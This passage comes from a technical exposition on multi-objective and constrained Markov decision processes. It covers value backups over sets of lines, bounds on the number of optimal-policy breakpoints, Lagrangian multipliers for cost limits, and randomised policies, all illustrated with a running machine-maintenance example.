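For the machine, the calculation starts with the single line 0 in both states. In Good, the first backup gives 2 for slow, 2.5 − 0.5λ for medium and 6 − λ for fast. Medium is never the highest, so the set for Good is {6 − λ, 2}. In Worn, run gives 3 − 2λ and repair gives −λ, and both stay in the set because they cross at λ = 3.

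For the second backup, slow leads back to Good, so its lines are 2 + ½(6 − λ) = 5 − 0.5λ and 2 + ½ × 2 = 3. The other actions work in the same way:

| State | Action | Lines | Lines that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | slow | 5 − 0.5λ, 3 | both |
| Good | medium | 5.5 − λ, 3.5 − 0.5λ | none |
| Good | fast | 7.5 − 2λ, 6 − 1.5λ | 7.5 − 2λ |
| Worn | run | 4.5 − 3λ, 3 − 2.5λ | 4.5 − 3λ |
| Worn | repair | 3 − 1.5λ, 1 − λ | both |

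These are the best totals over two periods. The line 5 − 0.5λ is the total for the plan "slow now, fast in the last period", which takes different actions in the same state at different times.

The machine has no random transitions, so step 2 was trivial. Suppose a repair succeeded only half the time. After the first backup, the continuation of repair would be the average of a line from {6 − λ, 2} and a line from {3 − 2λ, −λ}. Of the four combinations, 4.5 − 1.5λ is highest up to λ = 3, 3 − λ from 3 to 4, and 1 − 0.5λ beyond 4. The fourth, 2.5 − λ, is never highest. The best combination at each weight uses the best line from each set. With two objectives, a program can therefore merge two ordered lists of breakpoints instead of forming all pairs. For sets of 10 and 20 lines, merging gives at most 29 lines, while forming all pairs gives 200.

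The same observation proves the method correct. At any fixed weight, each set can be replaced by its highest value, because the highest value in a combined set is the larger of the two highest values, and the highest value in a sum of sets is the sum of their highest values. Barrett and Narayanan conclude that at every weight the recursion gives exactly the same numbers as ordinary value iteration and converges just as fast. They tested it on a small grid where an agent gathers two resources and risks attack by enemies, and found six policies that are optimal for some non-negative weights on the three objectives.

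### The weight as a belief

Many of these methods come from work on partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the decision-maker sees only imperfect signals of the state and so acts on a belief, a list of probabilities for the possible states. Sondik showed in the early 1970s that if the value function is piecewise linear and convex in the belief, it stays so after a backup (described in Hauskrecht, 2000, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). A program can therefore store the value function as a finite set of linear functions and prune those that are never highest.

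Roijers and colleagues describe how White and Kim (1980) turned a problem with several objectives into one of this kind. In the new problem, only one objective counts, but the decision-maker does not know which. If output counts with probability 1 − w and cost with probability w, the expected reward is (1 − w)r − wc. This is the weighted sum in its second notation, with the weight as the belief. The decision-maker sees the machine's state perfectly but never learns anything about which objective counts, so w never changes.

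The constant belief makes the problem much easier than a general partially observable one. Sondik's result covers any finite number of backups, but Hauskrecht warns that it does not make the infinite-horizon value function piecewise linear. In general, that function can have infinitely many pieces, and no algorithm can solve all such problems exactly. Here, the infinite-horizon value function has finitely many pieces because every value of w defines an ordinary Markov decision process with the same finite list of deterministic policies. Roijers and colleagues consider the translation inefficient because a general-purpose solver for partially observable problems does not use this fact.

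### Finite and infinite horizons

If the process ends after H periods, H backups give the exact best total and an optimal plan for every weight, state and number of periods left. With an infinite horizon, the lines approach the correct ones but never reach them.

After three backups, the machine's lines from Good are 8.25 − 2.5λ, 7.5 − 1.75λ, 4.5 − 0.25λ and 3.5, with breakpoints at 1, 2 and 4. The breakpoint at 4 exists only because the horizon is finite. In the last period, wear has no later periods to affect, so running fast is worthwhile up to λ = 4, however many backups follow. After n backups, the two lines that meet at λ = 4 differ by (4 − λ)/2ⁿ⁻¹, so they merge only in the limit. From the third backup on, the set for Good always has four or five lines, although three policies cover all weights. This contradicts Barrett and Narayanan's expectation that each set will eventually contain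 exactly one point per optimal policy.

Their pseudocode repeats the backups "while not converged" but doesn't specify a test for convergence. Hauskrecht gives a standard test. If no value changed by more than ε in the last backup, the current values are within γε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. On the machine, the third backup changes no value by more than 0.75 for λ between 0 and 3. With γ = ½, the remaining error is therefore at most 0.75, and it equals 0.75 at λ = 0, where the true total is 9 and the current total is 8.25. The range of weights has to be bounded because the difference between two lines with different slopes grows without limit as λ grows.

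This test bounds the error in the totals but does not identify the breakpoints. The first action behind each line is a better guide to those. After three backups, the best first action changes from fast to slow at λ = 2 in Good, and from run to repair at λ = 1 in Worn. These policies and breakpoints are already correct, although none of the lines is correct yet. The owner can now compute the exact returns of the three policies and check their advantages at the ends of their intervals. If the check fails, more backups are needed.

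Finite-horizon problems with two objectives are easier to solve when the breakpoints are stored in order. Roijers and colleagues report that Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) stored them this way and proved that this representation needs less time and memory than the one used in convex hull value iteration. The method also works when the states are continuous, and Lizotte and colleagues applied it to data from randomised drug trials.

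### A linear program for finite horizons

Mifrani and Noll formulate the finite-horizon problem as a linear program with several objectives. This program resembles the occupancy program but has separate variables and flow constraints for each period. A policy is efficient exactly when its state-action probabilities are an efficient solution of this program.

Their algorithm first solves the program for one set of positive weights to find an efficient corner. It then tests each neighbouring corner for efficiency by checking whether a small auxiliary linear program is bounded, and adds the efficient ones to a list of corners to explore. This finds every efficient corner, because a path of edges through efficient corners connects any two of them.

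In the engineering test, a designer chooses each of a system's two components from several alternatives that differ in cost and reliability. The system works only if both components do, so its reliability is the product of theirs, and the test uses logarithms to turn this product into a sum. A coin toss decides which component the designer considers first, and the choice for a component may depend on whether it comes first or second. With 5 alternatives for each component, there are 625 deterministic policies, of which an average of 12.5 were efficient over 100 random instances. With 100 alternatives for each, an average of only 30.7 of the 100 million policies were efficient.

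A planner needs even fewer policies to cover all weights than these figures suggest. The paper lists ten efficient policies for one instance, but only four are at corners of the Pareto front. The other six form three pairs with equal returns, each pair halfway along a side. These six policies use one alternative for a component if it comes first and another if it comes second. Both orders are equally likely, so their returns are the average of those at the two ends of the side. Each of the six is optimal at a single weight. The Eisner–Severance method would normally find the four corner policies with seven solves.

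### Which method to use

For a discounted process of moderate size with known transition probabilities, the sweep is usually the best choice. It gives exact breakpoints for every starting state, and after the first step, each switch usually takes far less computation than solving the process from scratch.

The Eisner–Severance method is preferable when the planner has a fast solver but no access to its internals, or when the process is too large for the sweep's matrices. It can also run on several computers at once, because the two parts of a split interval are independent, whereas the sweep has to find its breakpoints in order. It is also efficient when many states switch at the same weight. If the coin process had 20 equally likely states instead of two, each with an output of 1 and a cost of 1 for "on", the sweep would switch the states off one by one at λ = 1, while the Eisner–Severance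 method would need three solves, one at each end and one at λ = 1.

Backing up sets of lines works well for short horizons, especially when rewards or transition probabilities change from period to period. The sweep can handle such problems only by treating each combination of state and period as a separate state. Backing up sets is slow over an infinite horizon with a discount factor close to 1. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 690 backups to guarantee that the initial error falls by a factor of 1,000, and each backup updates and prunes the sets for all states. Mifrani and Noll's enumeration is worth the extra work when the planner wants to choose among all efficient deterministic policies, including those that tie at a breakpoint.

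## How many breakpoints there can be

A process has at most as many optimality intervals as deterministic policies, so the number of breakpoints is at most one less than the product of the numbers of actions in each state. For the machine, this limit is five, and the actual number is two. The difference between the limit and the actual number matters more for larger processes, because an exact method has to find every breakpoint. In the worst case, the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of states. It grows more slowly when transitions are deterministic, and in many structured problems it is at most the number of states.

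### Shortest paths with two costs

Researchers have studied the number of breakpoints most closely for shortest paths. In a directed graph with a start s and a target t, each edge has length b + aλ, where b could be the travel time on a road and a the toll. The length of each path is a straight line in λ, and the shortest length at each λ is given by the lowest line there.

Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2019), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, credit Carstensen (1983) with the first proof that a graph with n vertices can have at least n^(c log n) pieces, for some constant c > 0. Mulmuley and Shah (2001) simplified the proof and showed that on the order of (log n)³ bits per coefficient are enough. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan extend the result to planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. This refutes Nikolova's 2009 conjecture that planar graphs have only polynomially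 many pieces. A polynomial bound would have helped with road networks, which are mostly planar.

Gusfield had already proved an upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)), so only the constant in the exponent remains open. This growth is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential. For n = 1,024, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰ with base-2 logarithms, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴. Gusfield's bound rules out exponentially long solution lists for shortest paths, although Nemesch and colleagues include shortest paths among the problems that can have them.

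The upper bound comes from cutting paths in half. Suppose the graph has L layers of n vertices between s and t, and every edge leads to the next layer. Let f(L) be the largest number of paths needed to cover all weights. With one layer, f(1) = n. With more layers, take any vertex v in the middle one. Whenever the shortest path goes through v, its two halves are shortest paths from s to v and from v to t. Each half goes through at most f(L′) versions as λ rises, where L′ is the number of layers in each half, and a version that drops out never has to return. At most 2f(L′) of the listed paths therefore go through v. Since there are n choices of v,

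f(2ᵏ − 1) ≤ 2n f(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1), and therefore f(2ᵏ − 1) ≤ ½(2n)ᵏ.

A graph with seven layers of ten vertices can have ten million paths, but ½ × 20³ = 4,000 of them are enough to include an optimal path for every weight.

### How the intervals multiply

The lower bound comes from repeatedly building a larger graph out of copies of a smaller one. Each round roughly triples the graph's size and splits every interval into n new ones, so m rounds give nᵐ intervals. When m is log n rounded down, Gajjar and Radhakrishnan's graph has at most 6n⁸ vertices, plus the target.

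The smaller graph has a row of entrances numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. When λ is in interval d, starting from entrance b adds b × α(d) to the length, where α(d) marks the position of the interval. In front of this graph, the construction places a link that moves the path up by r entrances, where r is between 1 and n. After rescaling, the link adds r(r + 1)/2 − rλ. Moving up by r entrances therefore adds

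r(r + 1)/2 − rλ + rα(d) = r(r + 1)/2 − r(λ − α(d)).

The best choice is r = 1 until λ − α(d) reaches 2, then r = 2 until it reaches 3, and so on up to n. The same sequence occurs in every interval, because the choice depends only on λ − α(d). Placing two more copies of a smaller graph in front of the link makes the extra length for each entrance proportional to the entrance's number again, so the next round can use the larger graph in the same way.

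### From paths to policies

A shortest-path problem on a graph without cycles is a Markov decision process with deterministic transitions, where the vertices are states and the edges are actions. An edge of length b + aλ has reward −b and cost a, and the process stops at the target. Maximising V − λC then means minimising the path's length. Without cycles, every path ends, so undiscounted totals are finite.

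Discounting multiplies an edge's reward and cost by γⁱ if the path takes it after i steps. In a layered graph, i is the same for all edges that leave the same layer, so dividing their rewards and costs by γⁱ cancels the discount. The breakpoints are then the same for every γ between 0 and 1. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* shows how to turn any graph without cycles into a layered one by splitting long edges with extra vertices that add no length. Even without rescaling, a discount factor close enough to 1 preserves all the pieces, because each piece contains a weight at which its path is strictly best, and a small enough change in the totals keeps it so.

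The pieces must also occur at nonnegative weights. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2010) point out in *Two-Phase Algorithms for the Parametric Shortest Path Problem* that they do in Carstensen's example, where both coefficients of every edge are positive. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan's intervals also lie entirely in this range.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) extends the lower bound to processes with random transitions, where the two returns are the probabilities of reaching a red state and a blue state. Choosing an edge leads to the next vertex with probability ½, and to red or blue with small probabilities that are higher when the edge's first or second cost, respectively, is lower. The process is still running after i steps with probability about 2⁻ⁱ, so the probabilities of moving to red and blue at that point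 include a factor of 2ⁱ to compensate. This is the same rescaling as above with γ = ½. The corners of the Pareto front then correspond one to one to those of the shortest-path problem.

### Random transitions can give exponentially many

Random transitions can produce many more breakpoints than the shortest-path bound allows. In the shortest-path construction, each round needs a longer row of entrances. With random transitions, two states can replace the row. An action that leads to one with probability 1 − t and to the other with probability t can have any value between theirs. The number of intervals can then double with every two states added.

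Consider a process with layers numbered from k down to 0. It starts in state A of layer k, moves down one layer per period without discounting, and ends after layer 0. State A₀ gives nothing, and state B₀ gives an output of 1 at a cost of 1. In the higher layers, each state has two actions, neither of which has a cost:

| State | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Aⱼ | go to A in the next layer | go to A with probability ¼, B with probability ¾ |
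| Bⱼ | output 3/16ʲ; go to A with probability ¾, B with probability ¼ | output −3/16ʲ; go to B |

The cost of a policy is the probability that it ends in B₀. Write x = 1 − λ, so that B₀ is worth x and A₀ is worth 0. The best totals one layer up are

A₁ = max(0, ¾x) and B₁ = max(¼x + 3/16, x − 3/16).

As x rises, B₀ overtakes A₀ once, at x = 0, but B₁ overtakes A₁ twice, at x = −¾ and x = ¾. The difference B₁ − A₁ equals ¼(x + ¾) between x = −1 and x = −½, and ¼(x − ¾) between x = ½ and x = 1.

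The same doubling happens in every layer. Let h = 4⁻ʲ, and suppose that for x between a − h and a + h, the best total from Aⱼ is linear in x and the best total from Bⱼ exceeds it by h(x − a). This is true for j = 0 with a = 0. The second action in layer j + 1 then becomes best for Aⱼ₊₁ at x = a, so the best total from Aⱼ₊₁ bends there.

Now take two smaller intervals, each extending h/4 on either side of its centre, with centres at a − ¾h and a + ¾h. In the lower one, the first action is best in both states of layer j + 1, and in the upper one, the second action is best in both. On the lower interval, the total from B therefore exceeds the total from A by

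¼h(x − a) + 3h²/16 = (h/4)(x − a + ¾h),

and on the upper interval by (h/4)(x − a − ¾h). Both have the assumed form, with h/4 in place of h, so the argument applies again in the next layer.

After k layers there are 2ᵏ such intervals. On each one, the optimal cost from Aₖ is ¾ times a sum of some of the numbers 1, ¼, 1/16, …, 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. No two intervals use the same selection of numbers, and the sums are all different. The process therefore has at least 2ᵏ − 1 breakpoints, all between λ = 0 and λ = 2. It needs only 2k + 1 states, because it never visits B in the top layer. With 101 states, it has more than 10¹⁵ breakpoints.

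The two-layer version has five states, which is small enough to check by hand. Its best total from A₂ has breakpoints at λ = 1/4, 5/8, 1 and 7/4.

This process has 2k − 1 states with a choice of two actions, so it has 2²ᵏ⁻¹ deterministic policies. The number of policies, as an upper bound on the number of breakpoints, is therefore sometimes tight up to a factor of about two in the exponent. Discounting does not rule out this many breakpoints, since dividing the outputs and costs in each layer by the appropriate power of γ restores the same ones. Using long-run averages does not rule them out either. If the process restarts in Aₖ after layer 0, every policy returns there after k + 1 periods, so its long-run averages are its totals divided by k + 1, and the breakpoints stay the same.

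### Why long simplex runs are a different matter

Chakraborty and colleagues report that Murty showed the optimal solution of a general linear program can also change exponentially often as a parameter varies. These changes are the steps of Gass and Saaty's parametric simplex method. Researchers also call this method the shadow vertex rule because it follows the outline of the polytope's projection, or shadow, on a plane (*Exponential Lower Bounds for Many Pivot Rules for the Simplex Method*, 2024).

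Murty's result does not settle the question for Markov decision processes, because most linear programs lack the flow constraints of an occupancy program. Disser and Mosis (2023), in *A unified worst case for classical simplex and policy iteration pivot rules*, note that the classical simplex lower bounds, including the one for the shadow vertex rule, rely on deformed cubes and do not transfer to Markov decision processes. Proving a lower bound on breakpoints therefore requires constructing a Markov decision process, such as the layered one above.

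Other exponential bounds concern Markov decision processes but count the steps of policy iteration instead of breakpoints. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, shows that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds when it switches to the best action in every state at once, for both total and average rewards. Disser and Mosis construct processes with on the order of n states in which switching one state at a time takes at least on the order of 2ⁿ steps. This holds for three standard rules for choosing the switch, and for a procedure that alternates between them. Disser (2025), in *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules*, proves a subexponential lower bound for a class of rules that may compare improving actions by a fixed ranking, by their advantages and by how much they improve the total.

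All three results are for a single fixed reward, so the problems they cover have no breakpoints. They count the policies visited on the way to the optimum. Those policies need not be optimal at any weight, whereas every policy the sweep visits is optimal at some weight.

Disser and Mosis mention Spielman and Teng's proof that the shadow vertex rule takes only polynomially many steps on average after small random changes to a linear program. This suggests that very long lists of solutions are fragile. However, the random changes affect all the constraint coefficients, and an occupancy program changed in this way would usually no longer describe a Markov decision process. Still, the layered process does depend on very precise numbers. With k = 10, its smallest output is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so rounding the outputs to six decimal places would remove most of its fine structure.

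### A short list that is nearly optimal

Even when the exact list of policies is very long, a much shorter one can be nearly as good. The approximation method of Bazgan and colleagues, from the previous section, needs only polynomially many policies. A simpler method shows why this is possible when both objectives are costs.

Suppose the planner minimises K + λC, where neither K nor C can be negative, and solves the problem at a series of weights, each 1 + ε times the last. As λ rises from one of these weights to the next, the total for the policy that was optimal at the lower weight grows by at most a factor of 1 + ε, and the best achievable total cannot fall. That policy is therefore within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum at every weight between the two. With ε = 0.1, about 290 solves cover all weights from one millionth to one million.

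A range that contains all the breakpoints is enough to cover all positive weights, because the optimal policy does not change outside it. The largest breakpoint can be exponentially large in the number of digits used to describe the process, but the number of solves grows only with its logarithm. Where the total V − λC can be zero or negative, the planner can bound the absolute loss instead of the ratio. In the layered process, all costs are between 0 and 1, so the Dh/4 bound from the previous section applies with D = 1. Solving at 51 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 2 therefore gives a list of policies, the best of which is within 0.01 of the optimal total at every weight in that range. The same 51 solves are enough for the version with 101 states and more than 10¹⁵ breakpoints.

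Etessami and colleagues approximate the Pareto front with a list of probability pairs. For every achievable pair, the list contains one within a factor of 1 + ε in both probabilities. This guarantee is stronger than one for weighted totals because it applies to each objective separately. Computing the list takes time polynomial in the size of the process and in 1/ε, and relies on a theorem by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis about linear programs with several objectives.

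Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's general bound on the length of such a list depends on the ratio of the largest achievable value to the smallest. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (Compton, Lugosi and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence when the achievable values are non-negative and form a convex set. The returns of a finite Markov decision process form a convex set if the decision-maker may randomise, so the result applies whenever both returns are non-negative and to be maximised.

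Sometimes the planner does not need to store complete policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus* considers a planner who must reserve some first actions before learning the weights but can plan everything else afterwards. A list of complete policies that covers all weights needs one policy for every corner, even if the policies may randomise, but a menu of first actions can be exponentially shorter. In the layered process, for example, the planner only needs to keep both first actions available and can plan the rest after learning the weight.

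### When costs take few values

The optimal policy's cost falls at each breakpoint, so there are always fewer breakpoints than distinct costs among the deterministic policies. If transitions are deterministic and each of H periods has a cost of 0 or 1, the total cost is a whole number from 0 to H, so there are at most H breakpoints, however many states and actions the process has. The shortest-path lower bound therefore needs coefficients with many digits.

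Chakraborty and colleagues describe a related case that Karp and Orlin studied, in which each edge length is either a constant or a constant minus the parameter. In a graph with n vertices, the shortest paths from one vertex to all the others then change at most on the order of n² times. The shortest path to any one vertex contains between 0 and n − 1 edges whose length depends on the parameter, and this number can only increase as the parameter rises, so each of the n − 1 paths needs to change at most n − 1 times.

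*An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem* (2026) builds on Karp and Orlin's algorithm to find the cycle with the lowest average weight as a parameter varies. This is the long-run average problem with deterministic transitions, because every deterministic policy eventually repeats a cycle. If each step costs 0 or 1, the average cost of a cycle is a fraction between 0 and 1 whose denominator is at most the number of states. For 100 states there are 3,045 such fractions, so there are at most 3,044 breakpoints.

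The shape of the graph can also keep the number small. According to Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, Correa and colleagues showed that graphs built by joining parts end to end or side by side have at most on the order of n pieces.

Simple costs no longer guarantee few breakpoints when transitions are random. In the layered process, every cost is 0 or 1 and only one state has a nonzero cost, but the probability of reaching that state can take exponentially many values.

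### States that switch only once

The number of breakpoints is also small if the optimal policy never returns to an action it has dropped in a state. The action in a state with two actions can then change only once, so n such states give at most n breakpoints. In general, the limit is found by subtracting one from the number of actions in each state and adding the results. For the machine, this is 2 + 1 = 3. The machine has only two breakpoints because the action in Good changes from fast to slow, skipping medium.

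For restless bandits in which each active step carries a penalty of 1, this property is called indexability, and the weight at which the optimal action in a state switches from active to passive is that state's Whittle index.

The n indices determine the optimal policy for every weight. For example, if three states have indices 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5, these are the breakpoints, and at λ = 1 only the third state is active. When a decision-maker has many bandits but can activate only a few at a time, a common rule is to activate those whose current states have the highest indices, although this is not always optimal.

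Without indexability, a state can switch back. The two-layer version of the layered process shows how. It is not a bandit, since its only cost arises in B₀, but the same test applies to the actions in A₂:

| Weight | Best action in A₂ |
|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | second |
| ¼ to ⅝ | first |
| ⅝ to 7/4 | second |
| above 7/4 | first |

The optimal action in this state switches three times, so no single index can describe the state. The fourth breakpoint, at λ = 1, comes from a switch in A₁. With k layers, the optimal action in the top state alone switches at least 2ᵏ − 1 times, because in the layer below, the value of B rises above the value of A in each of 2ᵏ⁻¹ separate intervals and must fall below it again between consecutive intervals.

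### Threshold policies

In some problems, the states also switch in a known order. Luo and Pappas study a sensor that observes a system subject to random disturbances and sends its estimates to a distant receiver over a channel that loses some messages. The state is the number of periods since the last successful update, up to a fixed maximum. In each period the sensor either transmits or does not, and the aim is to minimise the average estimation error plus λ times the transmission frequency.

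The receiver's expected error grows with the time since its last update. If the channel is reliable enough for the rate at which errors grow, the optimal policy is therefore a threshold policy, in which the sender waits until that time reaches a certain value and then transmits until a message gets through. If the time is capped at 100 periods, there are 101 states and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ deterministic policies, but only 102 threshold policies, including the one that never transmits, so there are at most 101 breakpoints.

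Raising λ never increases the optimal transmission frequency, so the threshold can only rise, and each state switches from transmitting to not transmitting at most once. Finding the next corner of the Pareto front therefore requires checking only the thresholds just above and just below the current one, instead of one neighbouring policy for every state. Luo and Pappas can compute the returns of each threshold policy directly, so they obtain the whole front without solving a Markov decision process at any weight.

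Luo and Pappas test this on a model of a pendubot, a two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint. When 30% of the messages get through, the same threshold policy is optimal for all λ from 108.7 to 178.1. They take this as evidence that trying many weights is inefficient. They are right about a grid, since one with steps of 10 would find this policy seven times, but the Eisner–Severance method would avoid most of this repetition. The wide interval also means that an engineer who knows only that λ should be between 110 and 175 can already choose the best policy without a more precise estimate.

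## Spending limits and the weight that enforces them

A budget is often easier to state than an exchange rate. The machine's owner may not know how much output one unit of cost is worth, but may know that the expected cost must not exceed 1. The problem is then a constrained Markov decision process:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b, where b is the limit.

The weight λ is still useful because the owner can look for a value at which the best policy spends the right amount. In a finite process, such a value exists if at least one policy can respect the limit, but an ordinary solver run at that weight may return the wrong policy.

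### From the limit to the weight

Take any weight λ ≥ 0 and any policy π that respects the limit. Since b − C(π) is not negative,

V(π) ≤ V(π) + λ(b − C(π)) = J(π, λ) + λb ≤ v(λ) + λb.

Every weight therefore gives an upper bound, g(λ) = v(λ) + λb, on the output that the limit allows. The Lagrangian dual is the problem of finding the lowest such bound:

minimise v(λ) + λb over all λ ≥ 0.

A weight λ* that minimizes g is called a multiplier. For the machine with b = 1, g is 9 − 2λ up to λ = 1, then 8 − λ up to λ = 2, and 4 + λ after that. The minimum is 6, at λ* = 2, so no policy with an expected cost of at most 1 can produce more than 6.

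In many optimisation problems the true optimum is lower than the dual bound, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* describes the gap as generally nonzero but shows that it is zero in its scheduling problem. In a finite Markov decision process the gap is always zero if some policy respects the limit and the decision-maker may randomise.

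The proof uses the fact that g is convex and that its slope inside each interval is b minus the optimal policy's cost. If some policy with the highest output meets the limit, the limit does not bind and λ* = 0. Otherwise g decreases at first. Beyond the last breakpoint its slope is b minus the lowest achievable cost, which is not negative, so g reaches its minimum at some finite λ* > 0. The slope just below λ* is at most zero, so the optimal policy there, π₋, costs at least b, while the optimal policy just above λ*, π₊, costs at most b. Both policies are optimal at λ*, so choosing π₋ with probability θ and π₊ otherwise keeps the weighted return at v(λ*). With a suitable θ, the expected cost is exactly b, and the output is therefore v(λ*) + λ*b, which equals the bound.

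For b = 1, π₋ is fast with repair and π₊ is slow. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives an expected cost of 1 and an expected output of 6, which equals the bound. Without randomisation, the owner's best policy within the limit is medium, which is unsupported and produces 5, leaving a gap of 1.

Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the gap also vanishes for total costs under suitable conditions. With infinitely many actions, the multiplier may not exist. Beutler and Ross point out that if b equals the lowest achievable cost, the optimal policy's cost may stay above b at every finite weight. This cannot happen in a finite process, because its last optimality interval begins at a finite weight.

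The machine's multiplier depends on the limit as follows:

| Limit b | Multiplier | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any weight from 2 upwards | 4 |
| between 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 + 2b |
| 2 | any weight from 1 to 2 | 8 |
| between 2 and 3 | 1 | 6 + b |
| 3 | any weight from 0 to 1 | 9 |
| above 3 | 0 | 9 |

The multiplier is therefore a breakpoint if the limit binds and b does not equal the cost of any policy that is optimal over an interval of weights. It is also the rate at which the maximum output rises with the limit. At b = 1, for example, raising the limit by 0.1 allows 0.2 more output.

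### The cost staircase

The machine's optimal cost is a step function of the weight λ, with values 3, 2 and 0, so the owner cannot get a cost of 1 by tuning λ.

*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation* computes a longer staircase for a scheduler that tracks two sources over a channel where 40% of transmissions succeed:

| Weight | Fraction of periods with a transmission |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3.4 | 0.8185 |
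| 3.4 to 5.2 | 0.6012 |
| 5.2 to 10 | 0.5758 |
| 10 to 13.4 | 0.3448 |
| 13.4 to 40 | 0.1724 |
| above 40 | 0 |

Under a limit of 0.4, the multiplier is 10. At a slightly lower weight the scheduler exceeds the limit, and at a slightly higher weight it transmits less often than the limit allows. Limits above 0.8185 do not bind, because transmitting more often than that would not reduce the estimation cost.

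Settling for the nearest policy within the limit can greatly reduce production. If the machine's limit is 1.9, an owner who raises λ until the cost is low enough ends up with the slow policy, which produces 4, although 7.8 is possible within the limit.

Sometimes a deterministic policy meets the limit exactly, but tuning the weight may not find it. With long-run averages, medium has a cost of exactly 0.5, but it is optimal only at λ = 1. Slow and fast with repair are also optimal at that weight, so a solver may return any of the three.

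Finding the multiplier for one limit takes less work than finding every breakpoint. The method in the same paper solves at the crossing of two value lines, as the Eisner–Severance method does, but after each solve it keeps only the side that contains the limit. For the machine with b = 1, the best policy at the first crossing, λ = 5/3, costs 2, which is over the limit. The search then moves to the crossing at λ = 2 and ends there, without examining the breakpoint at λ = 1.

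In the paper's test, the crossing search took 4 iterations and bisection took 17. Thirteen of the bisection iterations narrowed the search within the interval between 5.2 and 13.4, which contains only one breakpoint. If the envelope has W pieces, the crossing search needs at most W − 1 iterations. This bound is of little use for a process with exponentially many breakpoints, whereas the number of bisection iterations depends only on the range and the desired precision.

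### One coin toss or many

An owner with a limit of 1 can toss a fair coin once and, depending on the result, run slow forever or run fast with repair forever. The owner can instead randomize at each visit to Good, but the probability of running fast should then be 0.4 rather than 0.5.

The two probabilities differ because the two policies visit Good at different rates. The expected discounted number of visits is 2 under slow and 4/3 under fast with repair. With one fair toss at the start, the machine therefore runs fast ½ × 4/3 = 2/3 times and slow ½ × 2 = 1 time. To produce the same numbers, a rule that decides at each visit must choose fast with probability

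(2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.4.

A fair coin at each visit would choose fast too often and raise the expected cost to 1.2.

In general, suppose two deterministic policies differ in one state, which they visit n₁ and n₂ discounted times. Choosing the first policy with probability θ at the start gives the same returns as choosing its action with probability

α = θn₁ / (θn₁ + (1 − θ)n₂)

at each visit. Denardo and colleagues give the conversion in the other direction, with starting probabilities proportional to α/n₁ and (1 − α)/n₂. For the machine these are 0.4 ÷ 4/3 = 0.3 and 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3, so the starting coin is fair.

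For long-run averages in unichain processes, Luo and Pappas prove the closed formula

α = θν₁ / (θν₁ + (1 − θ)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the fractions of time that the two policies spend in the state where they differ. Their proof divides time into cycles that begin at each visit to that state. Choosing an action there amounts to choosing which policy to follow for one cycle. The average cycle lasts 1/ν₁ periods under one policy and 1/ν₂ under the other, so the policy with longer cycles takes up more of the time than its share of the choices.

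The machine is unichain if the owner always repairs it when Worn. It then spends all its time in Good under slow, and half its time there under fast with repair. To divide the time equally between these two policies, the owner should choose slow at each visit to Good with probability ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3. The cycle from one visit to Good to the next then lasts an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 periods and costs an average of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so the long-run average cost is 0.5 per period, as intended.

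For a limit of 0.4, the formula in *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation* gives the more active policy a probability of (0.4 − 0.3448)/(0.5758 − 0.3448), or about 0.24. This is right if the scheduler draws one of the two policies at the start and keeps it, but a scheduler that drew again in every period with the same probability would generally miss the limit. Beutler and Ross warn in a footnote that it is "tempting-but erroneous" to treat long-run frequencies as linear in the bias of a coin tossed every period.

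The two methods have the same expected returns, but results vary more from run to run with a single toss than with a choice at each visit. With a single toss, the machine's discounted cost is either 0 or 2, a standard deviation of 1. With a choice at each visit, the standard deviation is about 0.67. The difference is larger for long-run averages. In the unichain version of the machine, a single toss gives an average cost of 0 or 1, so half of all owners exceed a limit of 0.5 forever. Choosing at each visit brings the average to 0.5 in practically every run.

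### Randomising in only one state

Beutler and Ross's main theorem in their 1985 paper is that an optimal policy can be followed by tossing a biased coin in every period to choose between two deterministic policies, which might differ in many states. A note added in proof gives the stronger result that one constraint never requires randomisation in more than one state, or between more than two actions in that state.

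For discounted returns, this follows from counting positive entries, as in the proof that the corners of the occupancy polytope correspond to deterministic policies. The spending limit adds one constraint to the n flow constraints, so a corner has at most n + 1 positive entries. If every state has a positive starting probability, each of the n states has at least one positive entry, so at most one state has two.

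*Time-average optimal constrained semi-Markov decision processes* (Beutler and Ross, 1986) studies the same problem for systems that stay in each state for a random length of time. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves that in a unichain process with K constraints on long-run averages, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most K states.

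Ross also shows that, with one constraint, a round-robin policy is optimal without randomisation. If the machine's average cost is limited to 0.5, the owner can repeat the sequence slow, slow, fast, repair. This produces 10 units of output in four periods at a cost of 2, which averages 2.5 units per period at a cost of 0.5. The rule is deterministic, but the owner has to remember the current place in the sequence.

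### A multiplier that never settles

When the transition probabilities are unknown, a common approach is to adjust the weight by trial and error. After each round the learner compares the cost with the limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − b)), where η is a small step size.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier, which rises when the cost is above the budget, "a learned price of constraint violation". The slope of the dual function g is b − C, so the update is a gradient descent step on g.

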